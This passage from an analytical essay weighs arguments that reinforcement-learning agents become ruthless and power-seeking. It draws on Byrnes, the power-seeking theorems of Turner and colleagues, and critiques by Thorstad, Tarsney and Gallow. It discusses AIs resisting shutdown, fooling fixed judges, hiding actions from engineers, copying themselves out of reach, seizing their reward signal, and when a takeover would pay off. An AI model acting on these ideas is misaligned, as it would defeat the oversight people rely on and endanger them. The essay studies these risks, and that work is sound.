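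The word "consequentialism" is also ambiguous. One commenter remarked that natural selection is a very slow form of consequentialist learning, since it keeps whatever reproduces. If the word covers every process that tries things and keeps what works, it is hard to think of a source of new abilities that it excludes. But then consequentialism doesn't reliably lead to ruthlessness, because natural selection produced humans, and most of them aren't ruthless. If the word covers only agents that learn from reward or plan toward an objective, the link to ruthlessness is more plausible, but it is less obvious that imitation is the only alternative. Byrnes told another commenter that he meant the source of power behind a family of techniques that includes most reinforcement learning and planning. That is closer to the narrower meaning, so he can't rely on the broader one to support the claim that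 imitation and consequentialism are the only two explanations.

### How far imitation can go

Byrnes credits imitation with most of what today's language models can do, but thinks it has a limit. A language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not well enough to learn a subject that is missing from its training data.

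Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment about a program that learns an Atari game by reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict every move the program makes as it improves over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and have it keep playing as the program would. The program improved by changing its own weights a million times, so the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes while its weights stayed fixed. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the original learning algorithm and running it. Byrnes thinks a real transformer can't, and that the only practical way to learn what a million steps of training would produce is to carry them out. Engineers who did that would be running the learning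 algorithm rather than imitating it.

A commenter objected that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent things too, and a model's failure to do so would show only that it was a poor imitator. Byrnes accepted that he was making a narrower claim, about learning that keeps building on itself for a very long time. The commenter then asked whether a model could learn from human examples the process by which people invent things, and pick up human scruples along with it. Byrnes answered that frozen weights can't hold such a process. This is a strong answer if the weights stay frozen, but developers can also let them change.

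Another commenter had seen a coding agent analyze data and reach conclusions that no human knew. Byrnes compared this to imagining a fuzzy pink microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies, which is new but easy to picture. He said that if an outsider can read a result and understand it at once, the result doesn't depart from the training data in his sense. This standard excludes many valuable discoveries, since experts often understand a good idea as soon as someone explains it. An AI could be economically and militarily powerful without meeting the standard. Byrnes's claim about the limits of imitation is therefore easier to defend as a claim about inventing whole sciences than as one about which AIs could be dangerous.

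### The sealed box

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes lasting updates while in use. It counts the note files that coding agents keep between tasks as an early form of continual learning, but describes current models as very weak continual learners.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show what the full ability would involve. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to explore, and leaves them there for the equivalent of thousands of years with no new text or instructions from outside. He asks whether, when the box is opened, the models will have made the kind of progress that humans made between 30,000 BC and today. Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them, but he argues that if it did happen, the models would no longer be the decent imitators that went in.

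The models would first need somewhere to store what they learned. Byrnes thinks this has to be their weights, for the reasons he gave about linear algebra. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* also finds a strong case that some of the most useful kinds of continual learning need weight updates, though it leaves uncertain which mechanism will work best.

The models would then need some way to select which new ideas to train on. Byrnes says that if they kept "whatever seems right", errors would pile up as they do in bootstrapping. He concludes that selection must depend on some kind of ground truth, which in practice is an objective. As the models trained on more ideas that served that objective, the influence of the original human text would fade. If each century produced as much training material as the models started with, human text would make up about 9 percent of the total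 after ten centuries.

Byrnes is right to ask what selects the ideas. He complains that people who work on language models often assume somebody will solve continual learning and don't ask how. But a ground truth doesn't have to reward ruthlessness. If the models test bridge designs in their virtual world, a designer's kindness doesn't affect whether the bridge stands. Training on the results wouldn't favor callous designers over considerate ones, though it wouldn't help preserve their consideration either. If the models instead had to win computing time by persuading a panel of judges, the better liars would have an advantage. How ruthless the models are when they come out of the box therefore depends on the tests used inside it. Byrnes can fairly respond that the models must also select plans and strategies, and that few tests of those are as clear as whether a bridge stands.

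The box also rules out human correction, which real developers could keep. Byrnes doesn't expect them to keep it for long. In a related exchange, he argued that a firm that kept pausing to inspect its AI's internal model of the world would lose to a competitor running 100,000 copies at full speed. He may be right, but this is a forecast about markets and regulation, and it doesn't follow from how an agent solves problems.

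### Continued character training

The commenter who expected training in good character to keep models decent proposed continuing it throughout their learning. If this training made up a tenth of all new material, it would still make up close to a tenth of the total after 99 centuries, while the original human text would have shrunk to 1 percent. The models could also check each update against their existing values. The commenter said that people do something similar, since they interpret new experiences in light of their values and often notice when success at a smaller goal conflicts with what they care about.

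Byrnes found the idea interesting but expects it to fail. As he understands character training, developers give a model a written description of good conduct and count on the fact that the words "I will be honest" make honest text more likely to follow. This works because the model learned from human writing, where honest text usually follows those words. If everyone who wrote them had immediately lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model's weights move from what it learned from humans, the less reason there is to expect those words to lead to honest text.

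Developers could instead use a separate judge whose weights never change. Byrnes thinks a model under strong training would learn to fool the judge, and that weak training would eventually fail to reverse changes in the model.

His objection is strongest against developers who let a model drift for a long time and then try to repair it. Continued training might renew the connection between the words and the conduct before that connection weakened much. Experiments could test whether the training would keep up, but neither side cited one that had followed a model through anything close to this much learning.

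*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a version of continual learning in which developers give a model a little character training each day before putting it back to work. It expresses cautious optimism that such training will improve. It also distinguishes bounded updates, which keep a model close to the version that developers tested, from unbounded ones, which let it drift arbitrarily far. Byrnes's argument about fading human influence requires unbounded updates, and the post expresses hope that companies won't release such models to the public.

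The post gives other reasons to worry, some of which don't require thousands of years in a box. A model that learns on the job may learn bad habits, just as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. A model may also reflect on conflicts between its values, such as being helpful and being harmless, and put one of them above the rest. The post notes that such reflection has led some people to extend their moral concern to animals but could also lead to atrocities. So a model's values could change a great deal without it becoming indifferent to others.

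Opinions differ on how durable a trained character would be. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* looks for methods that would make a model's character much harder to override, even by retraining its weights. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* is more doubtful, because language models are trained so differently from how people learn. It concedes that Anthropic's Claude kept a somewhat similar character through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This is evidence that such training doesn't always destroy a good character, but Claude's training involved far less learning than Byrnes has in mind.

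Continual learning would also make the dispute harder to settle by testing. The 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that many existing techniques for evaluation and alignment assume that the model stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months, until its refusals have weakened and the test results no longer describe it.

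### What would defeat the argument

It is hard to imagine a finding that would overturn the claim that great achievements need an explanation. The claim that imitation can't go far beyond human data would fail if a model trained only to imitate people, with no learning from results, developed a new field as rich as linear algebra. If a system did this through neither imitation nor learning from results, it would refute the claim that these are the only two explanations. Either discovery would give developers an alternative to reinforcement learning, but it would not make reinforcement learning agents any kinder.

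For such an agent, the argument depends mostly on the claim that search makes it ruthless. Byrnes has described three results that could confuse him, though he added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and got a model that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much of this training that its written reasoning was unreadable in any language. And he might be confused if the training produced results that the original model had almost no chance of reaching, roughly 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

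The experiment without pretraining would also need a model that understands people and can gain by harming them. A model that had learned only to prove theorems might not meet this requirement.

A more direct test would measure whether an agent gives up reward to avoid harming someone when it is sure that nobody will find out. In the vase example, this means measuring c when q is zero. If agents trained with known methods had a substantial c, and kept it as their search became more powerful, Byrnes would be wrong both that search makes agents ruthless by default and that nobody knows how to prevent it. If c shrank toward zero as search improved, even in agents that started out honest, that would support his argument in a way that reasoning from competence can't.

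## Checking the argument that most goals favor power

Byrnes reasons from how an agent finds its plans. An older argument assumes much less about the agent. Whatever a capable agent wants, it will usually get more of it if it has more money and computers and nobody can switch it off. According to this argument, we can therefore expect such an agent to seek power even if we don't know its goals. Researchers have since stated parts of the argument mathematically, which makes it easier to see what it proves.

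### From useful to pursued

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a version of the instrumental convergence thesis in 2008, and Bostrom restated it in 2012. Bostrom wrote that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Tarsney lists the usual candidates: survival, unchanged final goals, resources, information, better thinking and open options. A household robot can't earn button presses or stack plates while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on whichever of the two it wants. A robot that wants button presses also has a reason to stop its owner from rewiring it to avoid them, because it would then probably get fewer. Tarsney suspects that all the plausible candidates are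 forms of power or contribute to it.

In his statement, Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would be useful. Thorstad uses his bank robbery example to question this step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit.

The thesis matters because a well-known argument for AI catastrophe relies on it. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a 2021 report on the subject for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that by 2070:

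1. Powerful AI agents will be possible and affordable to build.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, which have the goals we want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
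6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each of the six steps in Carlsmith's version assumes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each step were 80 percent likely, the conclusion would be about 26 percent likely. Thorstad traces the usual support for the third and fourth steps to instrumental convergence. Power helps with many goals, which is a reason to expect misaligned agents to seek it. It is also hard to think of useful goals that power wouldn't help with, and that is a reason to expect alignment to be difficult. If doubts about convergence lowered those two steps to 40 percent each, the probability of the conclusion would fall below 7 percent.

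### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical version of the argument. It uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action. The reward depends only on the agent's current state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible return from every state.

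Suppose the owner of the household robot reaches for its main switch. The robot can let her press it, and then it stays off forever. Or it can go into the hallway and from there to the kitchen, the garage or the garden, where it stays forever. There are four possible end states, one of which is "off". Suppose also that the robot maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the end state matters.

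Turner and colleagues wanted a measure of power that captures an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. They draw a reward function R at random, work out V*, the best return the agent could get from state s, and average over all the draws. The full definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, because it has to take whatever reward that state happens to carry. In the hallway it can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. Escaping to the hallway therefore counts as seeking power.

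Four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, each a different reward function. Letting the owner press the switch is optimal only if the off state gets the 10, which happens in 6 assignments because the other three rewards can be arranged in 6 ways. In the remaining 18 assignments, or 75 percent, the 10 goes to the kitchen, the garage or the garden, and staying on is optimal.

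Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting rearrangements like these. In their proof, exchanging the rewards of "off" and "kitchen" turns any assignment that favors the off state into one that favors staying on. Different assignments remain different after the exchange, so at least as many assignments favor staying on as favor being off. The proof doesn't depend on the particular rewards, and it also works in much larger environments, as long as being off is only one of several end states the agent can reach. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

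The result about shutdown assumes that the agent gives the distant future as much weight as the present. A robot that cared only about its next reward would compare the off state with the hallway, and each would be the better choice for half of the random reward functions. Even without that assumption, most reward functions don't always favor the state with more power. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second move is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because for them the more powerful state is a detour.

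### What the count leaves out

The figure of 18 out of 24 is a probability only if all the assignments are equally likely, and training may favor some of them. Suppose each of the six assignments that favor the off state is w times as probable as each of the others. The probability that the robot's assignment favors staying on is then 18/(18 + 6w), or 3/(3 + w). If w is 1, this is 75 percent. If engineers trained the robot to accept the switch and this raised w to 27, it would be 10 percent. If the robot missed button presses whenever it was off and this lowered w to 1/3, it would be 90 percent. The count is 18 to 6 in every case, so it can't be used to predict how a trained robot will behave without an estimate of w.

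Turner and colleagues recognize this limit. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad makes the same objection with a moral example. He could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As in the robot example, 18 of the 24 ways to reassign those values make one of the crimes his best option. But this doesn't mean Thorstad had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, and thinking of more crimes wouldn't raise his chances, because his genes, his upbringing and his ability to learn made some values far more likely than others.

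This is a good objection to the bare count, but it doesn't show that training an AI resembles bringing up a philosopher. Thorstad thinks that even with quite imperfect moral learning and training data, a superintelligence could conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. A ruthless agent might well reach the same ethical conclusion and ignore it. His example removes a reason for thinking that w is near 1, but to show that w is large, he would need evidence about what training does to an agent's motives.

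The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would then favor going to Dreamland. A simpler version would give the household robot a standby light that can glow in any of nine colors, with each color counted as a separate off state. With nine off states and three others, the highest reward goes to an off state in 75 percent of the assignments, so staying on is optimal in only 25 percent.

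The obvious reply is that no sensible robot would care about the color of its standby light. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but says that it abandons the counting argument. To say which states an agent would value alike, we have to rely on knowledge of its goals. A defender could still insist that the difference between on and off is special, because a running robot can affect the outside world and a dormant one can't. That is reasonable for an agent whose goals concern the outside world, but it is an assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to require very few such assumptions.

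### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely have optimal policies for complicated tasks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the agent's decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that rearranging its inputs, such as the reward function, can change its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each input that leads the robot to accept being switched off can be rearranged into n different inputs that lead it to stay on, and no two of the original inputs can be rearranged into the same one. Then at least n times as many inputs lead it to stay on as to accept being switched off. For the household robot, n is 3, which again gives 18 to 6.

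A procedure that ignores the rewards and picks an outcome at random meets the requirement. A robot that chose by rolling a four-sided die would stay on three times in four, so it would count as tending to seek power. The theorem is general because it treats power-seeking as a pattern in outcomes, which an agent can fit without any motive for power. A robot that always let itself be switched off, whatever its rewards, would not be retargetable, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

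Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the DQN algorithm couldn't train an agent to leave the first room, so changing the rewards couldn't have sent the agent anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, is much better at exploring, and Turner and Tadepalli think different rewards could steer its agents to different treasures. They speculate that reinforcement learning will eventually produce real-world agents flexible enough that training on most reward functions would make them seek power. They are probably right that useful algorithms must respond to the reward function, since developers want to use them for many tasks. But developers can use the same flexibility to train an agent to do something safe, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they would end up with one of the dangerous reward functions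 it counts.

Turner had also come to doubt that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite his argument that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the agent will try to maximize reward in new situations. If he is right, counting reward functions isn't the same as counting agents' goals. Turner and Tadepalli connect the two by speculating that different rewards would train different goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Their speculation assumes that training gives the agent goals.

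### Agents that training has shaped

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the theorem. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which may differ from the reward function. They consider all the goals that would have led to the same behavior in training, which they call training-compatible goals. Training constrains a goal only in the states that the agent visits. If the household robot never encountered its main switch in training, two goals that assign the same rewards for spilled juice but different rewards for the switch are both compatible. We can therefore rearrange the rewards of unfamiliar states, and the swapping argument works as before. If the robot can reach n places where it could keep collecting rewards, and it gives enough weight to future rewards, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements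 favor avoiding shutdown, which is three-quarters for three places and 99 percent for 99 places.

Staying on also has an advantage in their model because the agent gets the off state's reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If γ is 0.9, a robot that receives a reward of 1 at every step in the kitchen gets a return of 10, so it would choose the off state only if that gave a reward of more than 10. The advantage also depends on the model's requirement that rewards be zero or more. If the robot received −1 at every step in the kitchen and −1 once in the off state, it would do better to let its owner switch it off.

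Krakovna and Kramar list their other simplifying assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the agent must not be able to get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and training must pick the agent's goal at random from the compatible ones. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a neural network doesn't learn a separate number for every state but applies what it learned in familiar situations to new ones. A robot that learned to let its owner switch off its vacuum attachment would probably treat the main switch similarly. The result is a fair warning that good behavior in training can't rule out resistance later, but n/(n + 1) is not an estimate of how often resistance would occur.

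*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think that training makes power-seeking more likely than the count suggests. An agent with far-reaching misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. Behaving well would earn it high reward, and training would then reinforce the goals that led it to do so. In the household robot's case, this would push w below 1. But the agent must already have misaligned goals, and good behavior out of real concern for the owner would earn the same reward. The argument is therefore a better explanation of how training might preserve a bad goal than of how the goal arose.

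### Keeping options open and disempowering people

A robot that resists being switched off may otherwise leave people alone. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they present this as an extrapolation from their results and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

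The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examines this gap in "Instrumental Divergence". As Thorstad reports the results, if we assume little about what an agent's designers wanted, we can expect the agent to favor only keeping its options open, keeping its present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also notes that a tendency to keep options open is weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. For example, a robot might avoid locking itself out of the garden without wanting to guard the gate to protect its access.

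Turner and colleagues give an example that supports Gallow's argument. Their theorem suggests that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it right away, because breaking it leaves fewer possible futures. The robot could therefore spare the vase without caring about it. Similarly, it might protect its owner without caring about her, because she pays for the electricity and may prove useful in other ways.

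But an owner, unlike a vase, might turn the robot off forever, which would end all of its other options. The robot could therefore have good reason to lock her out, even if it lost her help. People are safe from an agent that wants to keep its options open only while they are more useful to it than threatening. A ruthless agent would treat people the same way, so Gallow's argument gives a reason to doubt that it would always attack them, but no reason to think they would be safe.

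Tarsney also points out that one agent can gain power without taking it from another. In his example, a group of friends is ordering pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each friend then has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and won't defer, they have to compete for power, at least partly. Whether an agent's power comes at our expense therefore depends on how far its goals conflict with ours, which we can't learn from its interest in power.

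*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises the "wise fool" problem. The theorems treat agents as clever enough to overcome humanity, but model them so simply that the agents can hardly represent a reason not to. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. For a later paper, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused, saying it wanted to save lives and prevent suffering.

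The answer is evidence against the fear that an AI would take such an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence against ruthlessness, since a ruthless agent would also understand the question and could see the advantage of a reassuring reply. Thorstad accepts that moral understanding and moral motivation differ, and asks for an argument that superintelligent agents would lack the motivation. The theorems don't contain such an argument. They either leave moral concern out of the model or treat it as just one of the possible goals.

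### Tarsney's defense

Tarsney defends the thesis without relying on the special features of reinforcement learning. He describes an agent's situation as a tree in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy for moving through the tree gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set of lotteries. Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would do. This agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities come from a process that favors no outcome over another and excludes no pattern of preferences, except that the agent almost certainly cares which outcome occurs. He compares two positions, here called A and B, in four ways:

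| A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | is almost certain to choose A |
| A offers B's lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, and more | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends a relabeled copy of B's lotteries in every direction | is more likely to choose A |

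Survival is a good example of the first comparison. An agent that no longer exists has one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that still exists can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. Resources such as money and computing power may fit the second comparison if they help with every goal, but Tarsney admits that this requires quite a bit of idealization.

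Gallow objects that one can define power in a way that makes its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that his first two proofs are elementary, but says they still bear on behavior, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some loss or risk to reach it. He also concedes that real choices will rarely if ever fit the first two comparisons exactly, because almost every action closes off some option.

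He then proves that we can't always rank two options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose the household robot faces four possible outcomes. It can either veto one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. If the robot is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, the veto is better because its expected utility is 1 and the boost's is 5/6. If the robot is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, the boost is better, with 1/2 against 1/3 for the veto. So no measure of power can rank every such pair and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

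This problem largely disappears when one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility could do better, and near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it depends on what the agent expects to get otherwise. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a failed takeover leads to the worst, then an agent that expects 0.3 without a takeover should attempt one when the chance of success is above 30 percent. An agent that expects 0.95 would need a chance above 95 percent. So even an agent with no scruples might not attempt a takeover if people treated it well and it had little hope of succeeding.

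Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative about an AI that has many rivals. In a world like ours, even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life. On his analysis, the danger therefore depends partly on the balance of power between AIs and people, which developers and governments can influence.

An agent might also have a basic dislike of taking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to love it, so on balance it might still lean toward power. That reasoning is sound if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, but people who train an agent know a good deal about what they trained it to do. Tarsney says that real AI agents might predictably have values that discourage power-seeking, and he does not claim that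 their goals are random or close to random.

The remaining case for catastrophe then depends on a further premise that developers can't be very confident before deployment that they have trained out a dangerous tendency. Tarsney is unsure how hard this will be. He says a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for caution, but his proofs don't give that probability, because it depends on how training shapes the agent's goals.

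### How far the argument reaches

The theorems don't support the claim that agents exploit their objectives, because an agent can resist shutdown while pursuing exactly the objective its designer intended. Sometimes the designer would want it to resist, as in Turner and Tadepalli's example of a robotic mapmaker, which we would like to keep itself running.

They provide almost no support for indifference either, because a robot devoted to its owner also has a reason to stay on. It can't fetch her medicine while it is off. Thorstad notes that power in the sense of Turner and colleagues would help an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. Suppose ruthless robots would resist being switched off nine times in ten and caring ones six times in ten. Resistance would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise a 1 percent probability of ruthlessness to only about 1.5 percent.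 We would get much better evidence from what a robot is willing to do to its owner to stay on.

The argument supports expecting power-seeking, but only under certain conditions. An agent will often have a reason to gain some power if it plans well, cares about the distant future, can gain power easily and has no trained aversion to doing so. A robot that cares only about this afternoon's presses doesn't meet the second condition, and a robot that learned to respect its switch may not meet the fourth.

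Catastrophic power-seeking also requires that near-absolute power be within reach and that the agent's prospects be much worse without it. The agent must also either give no weight to the harm or value something else enough to outweigh it. An agent like the one Byrnes describes could meet all these conditions, so anyone who already expects it to be ruthless has good reason to expect it to be dangerous too. The theorems give no such reason to someone who doubts that it will be ruthless, because they are about what helps an agent reach its goals, whether or not the agent is kind.

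## Checking the argument from how reinforcement learning trains agents

The theorems about power are based on counting goals and don't cover how an agent gets them. In reinforcement learning, an agent's goals come from training, which changes its network a little after each reward. Byrnes thinks these small changes push a capable agent toward ruthlessness, so his argument depends on what the changes strengthen.

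### What one update does

A neural network's policy depends on its weights, written θ, and gives action a in state s the probability π(a|s). REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, changes the weights after each attempt by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s),

where R is the return that followed the action and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. The robot tries something, and the method makes it more probable in proportion to the reward that followed.

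Suppose the household robot again has to choose between mopping up juice and using the rug. A single weight, θ, sets the probability of mopping, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The last term of the formula is then 1 − p if the robot mops and −p if it uses the rug. Training starts at θ = 0, where each action has a probability of 50 percent, and α is 0.5. If the robot uses the rug and its owner presses the "approve" button for a reward of 1, θ falls by 0.25 and the probability of using the rug rises to about 56 percent. If she notices the lump and doesn't press the button, R is 0 and θ stays the same.

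On average, θ changes by α × p(1 − p) × (M − G), where M is the average reward for mopping and G is the average reward for using the rug. Training therefore makes the action that earns more reward more likely, but it does so slowly if the robot rarely tries one of the two. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a robot that mops half the time and about 0.001 for one that mops 999 times in 1,000. If using the rug earns more, θ at first changes about 250 times more slowly for the second robot. If the robot could also grab the remote control and press the button itself, but never tried to, no reward would ever strengthen that action.

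The formula refers to an action and a reward. It has no term for the robot's reason for acting.

### Do agents come to want reward?

Alex Turner, who also worked on the power theorems, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained this way probably won't make reward their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A household robot that optimized reward would rather press its own reward button than clean a floor unrewarded. But a robot rewarded while putting away trash is mostly processing information about trash at that moment, so training strengthens its handling of trash. It may later learn that the button causes these updates, but that knowledge gives it no motive to press the button if thoughts about the button never led to reward.

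One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce people who care about that above all else.

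Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that if the theorems' conditions held in real life, and cocaine on the other side of the world gave a huge reward, a person trained by such an algorithm would eventually go there and take it. The conditions don't hold, because they require the agent to try every action at least once, and an agent that did so would soon kill itself.

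Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which an agent learns what to do without planning ahead. Byrnes's agent plans, so if its critic scores button presses highly, the agent may decide to press the button itself, even if it has never tried that before.

Whether the critic learns to value presses depends on what the agent notices just before the reward. Byrnes's *Self-dialogue* (2025), a debate between an invented optimist and pessimist, compares two stories. In one, a machine hands you a cookie whenever there is a cloud overhead. You come to want the cookies, and you would happily raid the machine. In the other, a hidden experimenter uses a device to trigger your brain's reward system whenever you look at a cloud. You come to like looking at clouds, and you don't immediately lose interest in them when you learn about the device. A visible approve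 button is like the cookie, so it could well teach a robot to want presses. A hidden reward is more likely to make the robot want whatever it was doing when it was rewarded. The pessimist eventually concedes that even an agent that has explored everything need not want reward for its own sake.

In The Conversation, researchers argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward. They imagine a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is, and an agent that receives as reward the number a camera reads from the box. The two numbers have always matched, so the agent doesn't know which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward would match the number the camera reads, not the one on the box. The agent would then try to keep the camera reading a 1 forever, and would use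 all the energy on Earth to protect it from asteroids and humans who might interfere.

This argument begins with an agent that picks actions to maximize reward, and Turner doubts that training produces one. An agent that wanted the world to be good would have little reason to fool its camera, and it might avoid the experiment the way people avoid addictive drugs. The example is a good warning about reward maximizers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates them.

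Byrnes's argument doesn't require the agent to want reward. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he allows that an AI might sincerely want to write a great scientific paper. A copy of the AI loose on the internet could still help with that goal by stealing money, buying computing power and hiring ghostwriters. An agent can therefore be ruthless even if it optimizes imperfectly or has a goal other than reward. If Turner is correct, we have less reason to expect an agent to be obsessed with its reward signal, but that doesn't make it more likely to be kind.

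However, the formula is compatible with kindness. If the robot mops partly because it cares about its owner, a reward for mopping may strengthen that concern along with everything else that led to the action. An optimist then has to explain where the concern came from and why it would persist when acting on it reduces the robot's reward.

### Two routes to an unintended goal

An agent can end up with a goal nobody intended because the reward function was badly written or because the agent learned the wrong lesson from a good one. Byrnes discusses both in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton propose rewards that are built from measurements of the world and that users can steer. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours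 of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes answers that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or increase sleep by drugging the user.

Silver suggests that the system could respond to human signals of distress and happiness. Byrnes replies that an agent could force people to give the right signals. He also doubts that letting a second learning process choose among many possible rewards helps if every one of them is dangerous to maximize.

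His examples show that these rewards have bad maximums, but not that training would reach them. An engineer who saw the tracker on a paint shaker would switch off the agent and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works well today. He expects it to fail once agents can foresee the engineer's response and hide what they are doing.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even if the reward function is exactly right. In Byrnes's clearest example, many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. They follow their learned values, much as a planning agent follows its critic. Some people with addictions take medicines such as naltrexone, which in effect edit their reward function to agree with their values. This is good for the person, but an agent's programmer would be alarmed to see the agent edit its reward function in the same way.

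Training normally corrects the critic's mistakes after the agent acts and the reward arrives, which is too late for some plans. If the critic wrongly gives a high value to the robot's plan to copy itself to a computer its owner can't reach, a low reward afterward won't delete the copy.

A smart robot would know that its owner wants a clean floor, not a lumpy rug. This doesn't change the update, because R comes from the code behind the button, and her intention affects R only if it affects whether she presses it. The robot can use what it knows about her to clean better or to hide juice more convincingly, and training strengthens either behavior if she presses the button.

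A robot can't value what its owner means until it has some concept of what she means. Once it does value that, it will serve her better as it comes to understand her. So if a robot develops good goals early, greater intelligence helps it pursue them, but it doesn't fix a reward that favors something else.

### Rewards that are themselves learned

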